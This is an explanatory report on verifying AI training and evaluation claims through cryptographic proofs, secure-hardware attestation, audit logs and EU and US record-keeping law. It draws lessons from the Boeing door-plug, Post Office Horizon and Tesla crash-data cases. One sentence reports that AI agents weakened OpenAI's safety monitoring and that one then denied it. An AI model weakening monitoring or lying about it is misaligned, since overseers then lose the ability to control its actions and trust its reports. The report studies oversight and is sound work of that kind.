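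Proving how the triage model was trained may be feasible, because the model works with a table of measurements and could use a much simpler method than a language model. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, is among the most effective methods for such tables, and *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents the first zero-knowledge proof of training for it. Another way to save work is to leave the training steps out of the proof and show only that the finished model is close to the best possible one for the committed data, as *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) does. This suits methods such as logistic regression, which have a single best solution.

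Nobody has come close to proving the full training of a frontier model. Like FlashProve and Sable, the existing systems work on a whole-number copy of the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that developers commit to intermediate results during training, while auditor-controlled devices record the traffic between computers. The developer would then prove randomly chosen steps, using the chips' actual arithmetic. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a working demonstration would take about three years. Nobody has yet measured either figure on a real system, and the proposal lists 13 open problems. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and models that use only some of their weights at a time, both of which are common at the frontier.

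*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that most proofs of training hide the data and the model but reveal the training procedure, because the checker needs to know which procedure the proof covers. Many developers consider that procedure a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the model's design private.

The hospital would also need proof that none of its 1,000 test patients is in D-12. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit that can provide this kind of proof. The developer first proves that the committed dataset produced the committed weights, and can later prove that its answers to an auditor's questions about the dataset or the weights are correct. The questions need careful wording, because if the company had changed each test patient's age by a year, an exact comparison would show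 no matches even though the model would have learned almost the same thing.

### Hardware that signs a statement

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, often called an enclave, whose memory the computer's owner can't read or change through the operating system. The chip computes a hash of the software loaded into the enclave and signs it with a built-in key. An outsider can check this signed hash, called an attestation, with the chip maker's public key, much as an iPhone does before it sends a request to Apple's servers.

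Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to use enclaves for safety tests when the developer won't hand over its model and the auditor won't hand over its test. For the triage model, it would work like this:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the test patients.
2. An enclave starts up with publicly available software and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs the key together with the hash of the software.
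3. The company and the auditor each check the signature. The company sends its model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the test patients. The statement goes into a public log.
6. When the hospital uses the model, a second enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the log and refuses to run if they differ. Each ranking comes with a signed statement that connects it to the audited model.

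The last step covers models that stay on the company's servers, where the hospital has no file to hash. In an optional step at the beginning, an enclave compresses a large model and signs a statement that the small version came from it.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, which covered general knowledge, summaries and toxic language. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The enclave was slow mainly because it couldn't use an AI chip. The protection slowed it only a little, since the same number of processor cores produced just 2.04 tokens per second without it. Schnabl and colleagues expected a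 version with suitable AI chips to cost about five times as much as normal use.

Such chips exist, and they have improved quickly. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described secure hardware as unsuitable for attesting large training runs because the protection didn't extend to several AI chips working together. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reported on a system that also encrypts the links between chips and lets an outsider verify the whole system. But the largest training runs need protection for a much bigger system, with thousands of chips spread over many machines.

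Developers with older chips could combine secure hardware with random checks. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a fast but unprotected AI chip does the heavy training calculations. A secure processor keeps the official copy of the model, repeats a random selection of the calculations and records the evidence. The auditor then doesn't have to be present or see the data.

### When the owner attacks the chip

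An attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. Schnabl and colleagues list published attacks on secure processors that infer secrets from side effects such as timing, interfere with the protected program while it runs, or give the processor false information about its own memory. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws. AMD, for example, released a firmware update against an attack of the last kind. Because the signed statement identifies the firmware, an auditor can reject machines that lack the fix.

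Physical attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix presented TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They obtained keys that Intel's hardware uses to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can sign false attestations. Intel and AMD replied that their protections were not meant to cover physical attacks of this kind.

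That answer is reasonable for a customer who rents a computer in a guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers. It is much less reassuring for the hospital, because the company it wants to check may own the computers and have years to tamper with them. The machines would have to be kept somewhere the company can't open them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them. But a single broken enclave could then leak the model and the test questions.

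The parties also have to agree on the software inside the enclave. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated an arrangement that let them all inspect the code beforehand. This is easier to agree on than a visit by human inspectors, because people can't help remembering what they see.

### Rechecking a test result

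An enclave that releases only the overall score can conceal a questionable way of marking the answers. In the experiment by Schnabl and colleagues, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of the questions correctly on the test of general knowledge. But the marking program couldn't interpret about a tenth of the answers, and without those the score was 57.4 per cent. With a pass mark of 55 per cent, the model would have failed by the first method and passed by the second, and a signed score would have been genuine either way.

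Evaluation logs show these choices. A full log contains every question, the model's answer, the mark it received and the test settings. An outsider can add up the marks again, try a different marking rule, and look for answers that the program marked incorrectly. Suppose the triage company's program marks every answer containing "urgent" as correct, and 25 of the 970 passing answers say "not urgent". The correct score is then 945 out of 1,000, or 94.5%, which is half a percentage point below the pass mark.

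SWE-bench tests whether AI agents can fix real faults in open-source software. Teams on its public leaderboards publish the code their agents wrote and logs of the test runs. In *UTBoost* (2025), Yu, Zhu and colleagues wrote additional tests for two versions of the benchmark and ran them on the published code. They found 345 fixes that the leaderboards had counted as correct but that didn't work, which nobody could have found from the scores alone. The corrections affected 40.9 per cent of the entries on one leaderboard and 24.4 per cent on the other, and changed the order of the rankings.

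The logs can't show which marking rule is right, so the company has to fix the rule beforehand, along with the pass mark. But it shouldn't see the test questions in advance, because it could train on them.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines these requirements. The auditor first announces the marking rule and the range of acceptable scores. The developer then commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the questions. Finally, the developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof of the score, which keeps the weights secret.

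With this order, the hospital no longer needs to know what was in D-12. It could wait until the company had committed to version 3.2 and then test the model on patients who arrived afterwards, whom the company can't have used for training. Proving the test results also takes much less computation than proving the training, because the amount doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues needed 41 to 59 seconds with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds with one of 13 billion. At 131 seconds each, 1,000 patients would take about 36 hours. These times cover only the model's main operations, which Liang and colleagues measured separately, so a complete proof would take longer.

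The hospital can use each set of patients only once, because after the company has seen the questions, it can train version 3.3 on them.

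## What does the law require developers to record, keep and disclose?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed legal duties to keep records about AI, but as of December 2026 those that would cover the triage model do not yet apply. These duties cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients. Annex I lists product laws, such as the one on medical devices, and some AI in products regulated by those laws also counts as high-risk.

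The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The triage model is probably also a medical device, so it may belong to both groups. The new timetable does not exempt a system in both groups from the earlier date.

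Even then, the Act may not apply to version 3.2, which went live on 1 March 2026. The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. Until it makes such a change, the company could sell version 3.2 to new hospitals without keeping the Act's logs. If the company intended the model for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply.

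California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which starts on 1 January 2027, apply only to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The triage model falls far below that threshold. Its maker will mainly have to write and keep records under European law, while the American laws mainly require the largest AI developers to publish information.

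### Creating the record

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the company to draw up technical documentation before it sells the system, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, including the intended purpose, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, and the test methods. The person responsible must date and sign the test logs and reports. The triage company would have to explain why it trained the model to predict intensive care, where dataset D-12 came from, and how version 3.2 performed in February's test. The signature identifies who vouches for the report, but a date supplied by the company itself is weak evidence that it set the pass mark before running the test.

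Small and medium-sized firms, and "small mid-caps" just above that size, may supply the same elements on a simplified form. The European Commission still has to design the form, and outside assessors must accept it.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people notice when the system may be dangerous or has changed substantially, and that help the company and the hospital monitor it. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

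The triage company has to work out for itself what to log. To serve the purposes in Article 12, a log would need at least the time, the model version and settings, the patient's measurements, the ranking, any change the nurse made to it, and any faults. But the article does not mention hashes or tamper evidence, so a log that identifies the model only as "version 3.2" and is stored in an editable file might still comply.

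Technical standards should fill in some of this detail. A company that follows a European standard officially recognised under the Act is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duty. Two logging standards were still unfinished when Smith (2026) reported on them on 5 June in *Two standards, one architecture*. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft.

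According to the German engineering association VDE, the European draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as sensor values or performance, from changes around it, such as new users. The draft also covers how a company uses its risk analysis to choose which events to log. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international standard as a companion to a risk management system. The log may therefore miss risks that the analysis missed. If the triage company never considered children, it would have little reason to log how often the model ranks them as low priority.

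American drug and device makers have had a more exact rule since 1997. Part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11) governs electronic records required by other Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. Section 11.10(e) requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that independently records the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. Under section 11.50, a signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as approval or authorship.

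If the triage company stored its test results under Part 11 and an employee changed 930 to 970, the old number would remain visible. But Part 11 doesn't require anyone outside the company to hold a copy or a hash, so someone who controls the whole computer system could still rewrite both the result and the trail. The rule is also about changes people make to records, and doesn't cover what to log about a model's behaviour. The AI Act has no equivalent rule about edits.

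### Keeping it

Under Article 18, the company must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 19 requires it to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the hospital. Other laws can lengthen or shorten this period, and data protection law generally discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary.

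If a patient's family complained nine months after a long wait, the company would still have the ten-year file on how it designed and tested version 3.2. But the entry showing where the model placed this patient might be gone, and deleting it would not necessarily have broken the Act. In the note-drafting scenario of Ojewale and colleagues, some early entries could also have expired before the investigation ended. A regulator could argue that six months is too short for an emergency department, but the Act leaves that judgement to the company and the hospital in the first instance. Part 11 avoids this mismatch by requiring the audit trail to be kept at least as long as the record it describes.

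Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching these duties at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps, the maximum is whichever is lower. If the triage company is a small firm with a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine is €600,000.

### Showing it to an authority

Once the duties apply, different people will be able to see different parts of the triage company's records:

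| Who | What they can obtain | Article |
|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authority | Documentation, logs, training and test data; source code if the other evidence proves insufficient | 21, 74 |
| Equality body or similar authority | Documents it needs for its work, through the market surveillance authority | 77 |
| Hospital | Instructions for use, with the model's tested accuracy, and any logs under its own control | 13, 26 |
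| Patient | An explanation of the model's part in a decision with serious effects | 86 |
| Public | An entry in an EU database, with the system's purpose and instructions for use | 49, 71 |

The public could therefore read that the model ranked 97 per cent of critically ill patients as urgent, but only the market surveillance authority could demand the 1,000 cases and recalculate the score. An equality body investigating whether the model ranks women too low would ask that authority for documents, and the authority would have to get any it lacked from the company.

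The EU's AI Office supervises a different group, mainly systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. National authorities still supervise medical devices. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to retain data and documents. Such an order can stop a company from deleting its logs after six months, but it can't recover entries already deleted. Incomplete answers can lead to a fine, and a company that defies a formal demand can face a further penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

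The AI Office also oversees general-purpose models themselves. The Act's duties for their developers took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories with the most capable models give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test so that the AI Office can judge some of the answers for itself, and the Office can ask for more.

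New York's regulator will receive much less. The amending act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires developers with revenues above $500 million to send a new state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2028 the office will publish an annual review that gives information about incidents only in anonymous, combined form. Developers' fees will fund the office, which the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents as an important addition to California's approach.

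### Publishing it

California and New York require large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, developers must also publish a transparency report summarising the risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two states' requirements for these documents as identical. The final wording of New York's redaction rule is in section 1421 of its General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026).

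| | EU code of practice | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What may the company remove from the public version? | Details that would weaken safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information | What it needs to withhold to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws |
| Must it describe and justify redactions? | The code does not ask for this | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows |
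| How long must it keep the full information? | At least ten years after the model goes on the market | Five years |
| Must test records let a third party repeat the test? | Tests should be reproducible, but the detailed records go only to the AI Office, on request | No |

The five-year rule covers only information that the developer removed from a published document. Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps people make a weapon, and reports in a published summary that the model gave dangerous answers to 3 of 200 questions. If the developer blacks out the weapon's name in the summary, it must keep that name for five years. Section 1421 doesn't require it to keep the questions and answers, because they were never part of the summary.

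An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have closed this gap. According to the National Law Review, the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure. They would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* gives the same period for the unredacted safety protocol. For a model in service from 2027 to 2034, the developer would have had to keep the records until 2039. Under the final law, a developer that redacts a report in January 2027 could probably destroy the full text in January 2032, while customers are still using the model.

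Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the sponsors wanted stronger rules. The penalties also shrank. The original text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final limits are $1 million and $3 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The penalty clause covers missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents, but does not expressly mention destroying the unredacted text. California's limit is $1 million per violation.

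The final law does make a developer's published procedure binding. A large developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, can face these penalties, though honest and reasonable mistakes in such statements are exempt. This resembles the triage company's promise to keep to its pass mark, except that the developer can change the framework and has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could relax a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 5 March and publish the change only at the end of the month.

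### Cost, secrecy and enforcement

Companies complain mainly that record-keeping costs too much and that disclosure exposes trade secrets. The European Union partly accepted the complaint about cost, conceding in the Omnibus's preamble that late standards and late national preparations made the burden "heavier than expected". Besides the delay and the simplified form, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit some duties where product law already gives equal protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. It may limit the articles on documentation, logging and retention by the company, among others, so medical device law could replace much of what the triage company would otherwise have to do. This power does not cover the hospital's own duty to keep logs under Article 26.

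The FDA faced similar complaints about Part 11. In 2003 guidance, it said it would interpret the rule narrowly and would not normally enforce several parts of it, including the audit trail requirement. Companies could decide how much of an audit trail they needed based on the risk, but they still had to follow the other rules that required the records.

Vandendriessche and colleagues found that producing signed records automatically had a negligible effect on training speed. The larger burden is probably staff time. The same paper cites earlier research which found that the manual work of updating software bills of materials discouraged companies from using them. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence of employees resisting record-keeping imposed by accountability rules. They also warn that such records can be used for surveillance. For example, a log of how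 quickly each nurse accepts the model's rankings could help an investigator, but a manager could also use it to rank the nurses.

Legislators have mostly dealt with trade secrets by giving the authorities more information than the public. Article 78 of the AI Act binds authorities to confidentiality, and New York lets developers redact information if they explain why. New York's legislature found voluntary publication inadequate because not all developers provided consistent and sufficient information. The new office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements, which could in principle include more detail about tests.

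Regulators have had little time to enforce the AI laws. The AI Act's record-keeping duties for high-risk systems and the RAISE Act's publication rules do not yet apply. Only SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models have been enforceable during 2026, and the EU's rules for just four months. The FDA has much more enforcement experience. Its inspectors have repeatedly cited drug makers whose laboratory software had its audit trail switched off or let staff delete test results, usually under the general manufacturing rules rather than Part 11.

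## What goes wrong when the party being checked keeps the records?

Drug makers could switch off their audit trails because they ran the recording software themselves. Most organisations also keep their own records, so the people with the most to lose from an awkward entry often decide whether to make it, how long to keep it and who may see it. Records can also go missing without any dishonesty, because a form is tedious or because the people on shift have never had to fill one in.

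### The removal record that Boeing's staff never made

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the Alaska Airlines crew landed safely. Four bolts that should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards were already missing when Boeing delivered the aeroplane.

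The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the missing bolts to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. According to its report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), Boeing staff opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, could replace five damaged rivets beside it. Opening it required removing the bolts. Boeing's rules required a "removal record" for such work, but nobody created one. The record would have cancelled the earlier quality approval, listed the steps for putting everything back, and specified who must sign off each step. Someone closed the plug on 19 September without reinstalling the bolts, and no inspector checked it.

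The next day, when the interior wall panels already covered the plug, an inspector signed off the job that included the rivets. Every listed step about the rivets had a signature. She later told investigators that she had checked only the signatures and had not looked at the aeroplane.

On 6 September a contract mechanic recorded in the same paperwork that he had replaced the rivets, but Boeing's quality staff found that someone had only painted over them. According to Spirit, the mechanic had confused two aeroplanes. The quality staff could check his entry against the rivets, but with no record of the removal, they had no reason to look at the bolts.

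Investigators had to reconstruct the events from emails, text messages, timecards, badge records and photographs. One photograph, which an employee sent at about 6.39 pm on 19 September, shows the plug closed and three of the four bolts visibly missing. This narrowed down when the plug was closed to a period of about an hour and a half. But the investigators never learned who had opened or closed it. Nobody who gave a statement admitted to knowing, and Boeing kept its factory video for only 30 days.

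The NTSB blamed poor training, guidance and oversight, and did not conclude that anyone had hidden the work. The instruction on removal records was more than 50 pages long and listed more cases where a record wasn't needed than cases where it was. The employee who usually opened door plugs was on leave. From 2022 to September 2023, Renton had removal records for plugs on only six aeroplanes, while it was building at least 30 a month, so few employees had any practice. Boeing had known of problems with the instruction for at least ten years, and the aviation regulator had accepted corrections that didn't work.

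### Horizon's hidden changes

Horizon, a computer system built by Fujitsu, has kept the accounts of Britain's post office branches since about 1999. It was supposed to record every transaction, so the Post Office could compare the cash in a branch with the cash that should be there. The self-employed subpostmasters who ran the branches generally had to make up any shortfall, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, which was not working properly.

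The prosecutions relied on the assumption that only people in the branch could have changed its accounts. As late as 2015, the Post Office publicly maintained that nobody could edit transactions a branch had recorded. In December 2019, the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office*, a lawsuit by more than 500 claimants, that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change and delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that some insertions could look like the subpostmaster's own work. The court also found that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls. Until July 2015, the logs for Fujitsu's most powerful user accounts recorded when someone logged in and out but not what they did in between, so they could not show whether anyone had altered a particular branch's figures.

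Fujitsu also kept an archive of Horizon data. The Post Office could order extracts from it as evidence, but in many prosecutions it ordered none. Even a genuine extract could mislead. In 2012 Horizon lost its connection during a bill payment at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, and automatically reversed the payment. The standard records made it look as if the subpostmaster had reversed it, which he denied. Helen Rose, a fraud analyst at the Post Office, found the real cause with Fujitsu's help. She warned in 2013 that the Post Office was using the basic extracts in court and might give a false picture if it didn't know which further reports to request. A tamper-evident archive would not have solved this, because nobody had tampered with the extract.

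The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. The judgment quotes a barrister's advice from August 2013, written after he heard that someone had ordered minutes of a call about Horizon's problems to be shredded. Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions in 2024.

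A public inquiry has since taken evidence on all of this, and in July 2025 it published a first volume, on the human impact. The lawyers who handled the cases have not yet been fully held to account. Rose (2026) reports in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* that in October 2026 the board that advises the government on compensation was worried that legal regulators lacked the powers to investigate these lawyers.

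### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice restated this rule in its call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office objected that prosecutions might fail on technicalities. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section, and Parliament did so.

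A defendant may rebut the presumption that a computer was working properly, but she needs evidence of a fault. For a subpostmaster, most of that evidence was in error logs and bug reports held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. The Post Office was often the alleged victim, the prosecutor and the keeper of the evidence at the same time.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried to change the rule in February 2026. Her amendment would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that the relevant hardware and software were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March she proposed a softer version, which would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew this on 10 March, which left the presumption in place. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing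 campaigner for the subpostmasters, had the impression that the minister would rather change the Criminal Procedure Rules (Parallel Parliament).

The main objection to reform, which the Conservative government made in April 2024, is that almost all criminal cases use some computer evidence, so a new burden of proof could hold up prosecutions. But a court could treat a text message differently from a shortfall calculated by software, a distinction the Ministry of Justice suggested when it announced its call for evidence. Lord Arbuthnot also cited a letter from the minister describing stricter rules in three countries where prosecutions continue: France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication.

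Ministers have also argued that the Horizon convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that no legal presumption can prevent such failures. They are partly right, because under the old law a certificate signed by someone responsible for the computer could be enough to show that it was reliable, and the Post Office might have found someone willing to sign. But requiring the Post Office to show that Horizon was reliable would at least have given each defendant an occasion to ask for the bug reports.

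The courts also rely on software that can fail to keep their own files. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* cites revelations that the courts service covered up a bug that lost evidence, overwrote it or made it appear lost.

### The crash data that Tesla said it didn't have

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

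Tesla's cars record video and sensor data around a collision, which should help investigators establish what the driver and the software each did. Within minutes of the crash, McGee's car sent a file of this data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. When Angulo and the Benavides family sued, Tesla said it didn't have the data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs then hired a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer. Tesla later found a copy on its own servers. The company denied hiding the data, and one of its lawyers called its handling of the data clumsy.

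The plaintiffs used the data to argue that Autopilot had kept steering towards the junction without telling McGee to take over. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The jurors gave no reasons, so nobody can tell how much the dispute over the data affected the verdict. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

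The truth came out because the car's computer had survived for years and deletion had not erased everything on it. Without that computer, the plaintiffs would have had little evidence to contradict Tesla. A hospital whose triage model runs only on the company's servers has no computer like this to examine.

### Staff who shape the records

In all three cases the records came from employees with deadlines, targets and bosses. Chappidi and colleagues asked people in such jobs how record-keeping affected behaviour. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 400 people with software development experience. From these they selected 100 who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The 100 came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less.

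Eighty-seven per cent said their organisation recorded information about its system automatically, and 47 per cent said it also kept some records by hand. Twenty-two per cent had seen employees change their behaviour after record-keeping began. Many of these changes were welcome, such as taking more care with customers' details. But 23 per cent said employees had pushed back against the record-keeping or tried to evade it.

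One respondent described colleagues who made "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets and reversed them after the audit. An auditor who took a copy during the audit would have seen a consistent set of false figures. A log that preserves earlier values, as the American rule for drug makers requires, would have shown both changes.

Some of the resistance may come from how employers use the records. Forty-seven per cent of respondents said their organisation used them to monitor or improve staff performance, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". A nurse who expects her manager to count her disagreements with the triage model has a reason to stop recording them. Keeping safety records out of performance reviews might therefore make the records more accurate, though the survey did not test this.

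These percentages can't be treated as estimates for the industry because the respondents volunteered for paid surveys, nobody checked their experience or their stories, and junior staff may not know what happens before an audit. People who falsify records also have little reason to say so. The survey is good evidence that evasion happens in ordinary organisations, but the story of the reversed changes comes from a single person.

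### Attempts that nobody logs

A company can also mislead outsiders by logging only its successes. If a bad triage model has a 5 per cent chance of passing the safety test, ten attempts give the company a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one pass to report.

This makes every reported pass less informative. Suppose that half of all triage models are good and pass 95 per cent of the time, while the other half are bad and pass 5 per cent of the time:

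| Attempts allowed | Chance that a bad model gets a pass | Share of passing models that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 82% |
| 10 | 40% | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | 61% |

The calculation assumes the attempts are independent. Running an unchanged model on the same 1,000 patients would often give the same score each time, so the company would have to draw new patients, use different random settings or adjust the model slightly. Developers do all of these for legitimate reasons, so someone can produce a misleading pass without intending to cheat.

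Repeated attempts do little harm if the hospital knows about them. The hospital could demand a test so strict that a bad model would pass only 0.5 per cent of the time. Ten attempts would then give a bad model a 4.9 per cent chance of passing, about the same as one attempt at the original test. The hospital needs a reliable count of the attempts to set the right standard.

### Taking the record out of the maker's hands

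Numbering provides that count if someone other than the company assigns each number before anyone knows the result. If the hospital's server numbers each attempt as it starts and the company submits attempt 7, the hospital can ask about the other six. Numbers that the company assigns afterwards don't serve this purpose. Numbering would not have helped with the door plug, because nobody started a removal record and the sequence would have had no gap.

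Keeping the log elsewhere addresses more of these failures. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring and that one of them had then denied it. The system under audit should therefore not control its own log.

The custodian also has to be independent. Fujitsu held Horizon's data for the Post Office, but it had built the system and had its own reputation and contract to protect. Outside custody gives more people access to sensitive data. A company can reduce this risk by depositing only hashes, but a hash can't replace a lost file. If Tesla's cars had automatically sent a hash of each crash file to a regulator, the plaintiffs could have proved that the file had existed, but they would still have needed the file itself to learn what happened.

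A custodian can't preserve an entry that was never made, so outsiders also need other records to compare with the log. At Renton, the work on the rivets required access through the plug, and Boeing had a record of that work. A simple check could have shown whether every such job had a matching record of the plug's removal. This kind of check takes little effort, but someone has to work out beforehand which records should agree.

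Boeing's planned redesign relies less on paperwork. The bolts would hang from cords when removed, and workers could not fit the wall panels until they had engaged two extra locking devices. In May 2025, Boeing was still seeking certification and expected to begin fitting the parts to new aeroplanes during 2026.

Independent records also have to last until someone needs them. The voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines flight kept only two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident before anyone switched it off. The NTSB lists more than 20 investigations since 2018 that had the same problem. A 2024 American law requires recorders that keep 25 hours and gives airlines six years to replace the old ones.

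Whistleblowers can reveal failures that the records don't show, but they often come late. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, spoke publicly about remote access to Horizon in 2015, more than ten years after leaving the company. It might have remained his word against Fujitsu's, but during the *Bates* case the company's own witnesses had to correct their evidence and concede much of his account. At Boeing, even federal investigators found no one who said they knew who had opened the plug. Laws against retaliation, such as the protections for some safety staff in California's SB 53, make it safer to speak up, but they don't help if the person who knows is also the person at fault.

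### Presuming the worst

Courts can also hold a missing record against whoever should have kept it. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. Under this approach, doubt counts against the party that controls the evidence, which is the reverse of what the subpostmasters faced.

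Modern American law applies the idea cautiously to electronic records. Under a federal rule amended in 2015, a court may tell a jury to presume that lost data were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them and intended to keep them from the other side. If the party was only careless, the court can order milder measures. The duty to preserve data generally begins when a party should expect a lawsuit, so Boeing's routine deletion of video after 30 days, months before the accident, would probably not breach it. The rule also covers only data that nobody can restore or replace, and the plaintiffs in the Tesla case recovered the missing data.

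Requiring intent protects organisations that lose files by accident, but the other side must then prove intent, often without access to the organisation's internal messages. A new European Union directive on product liability, which covers software, including AI, avoids this problem. If a company fails for any reason to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

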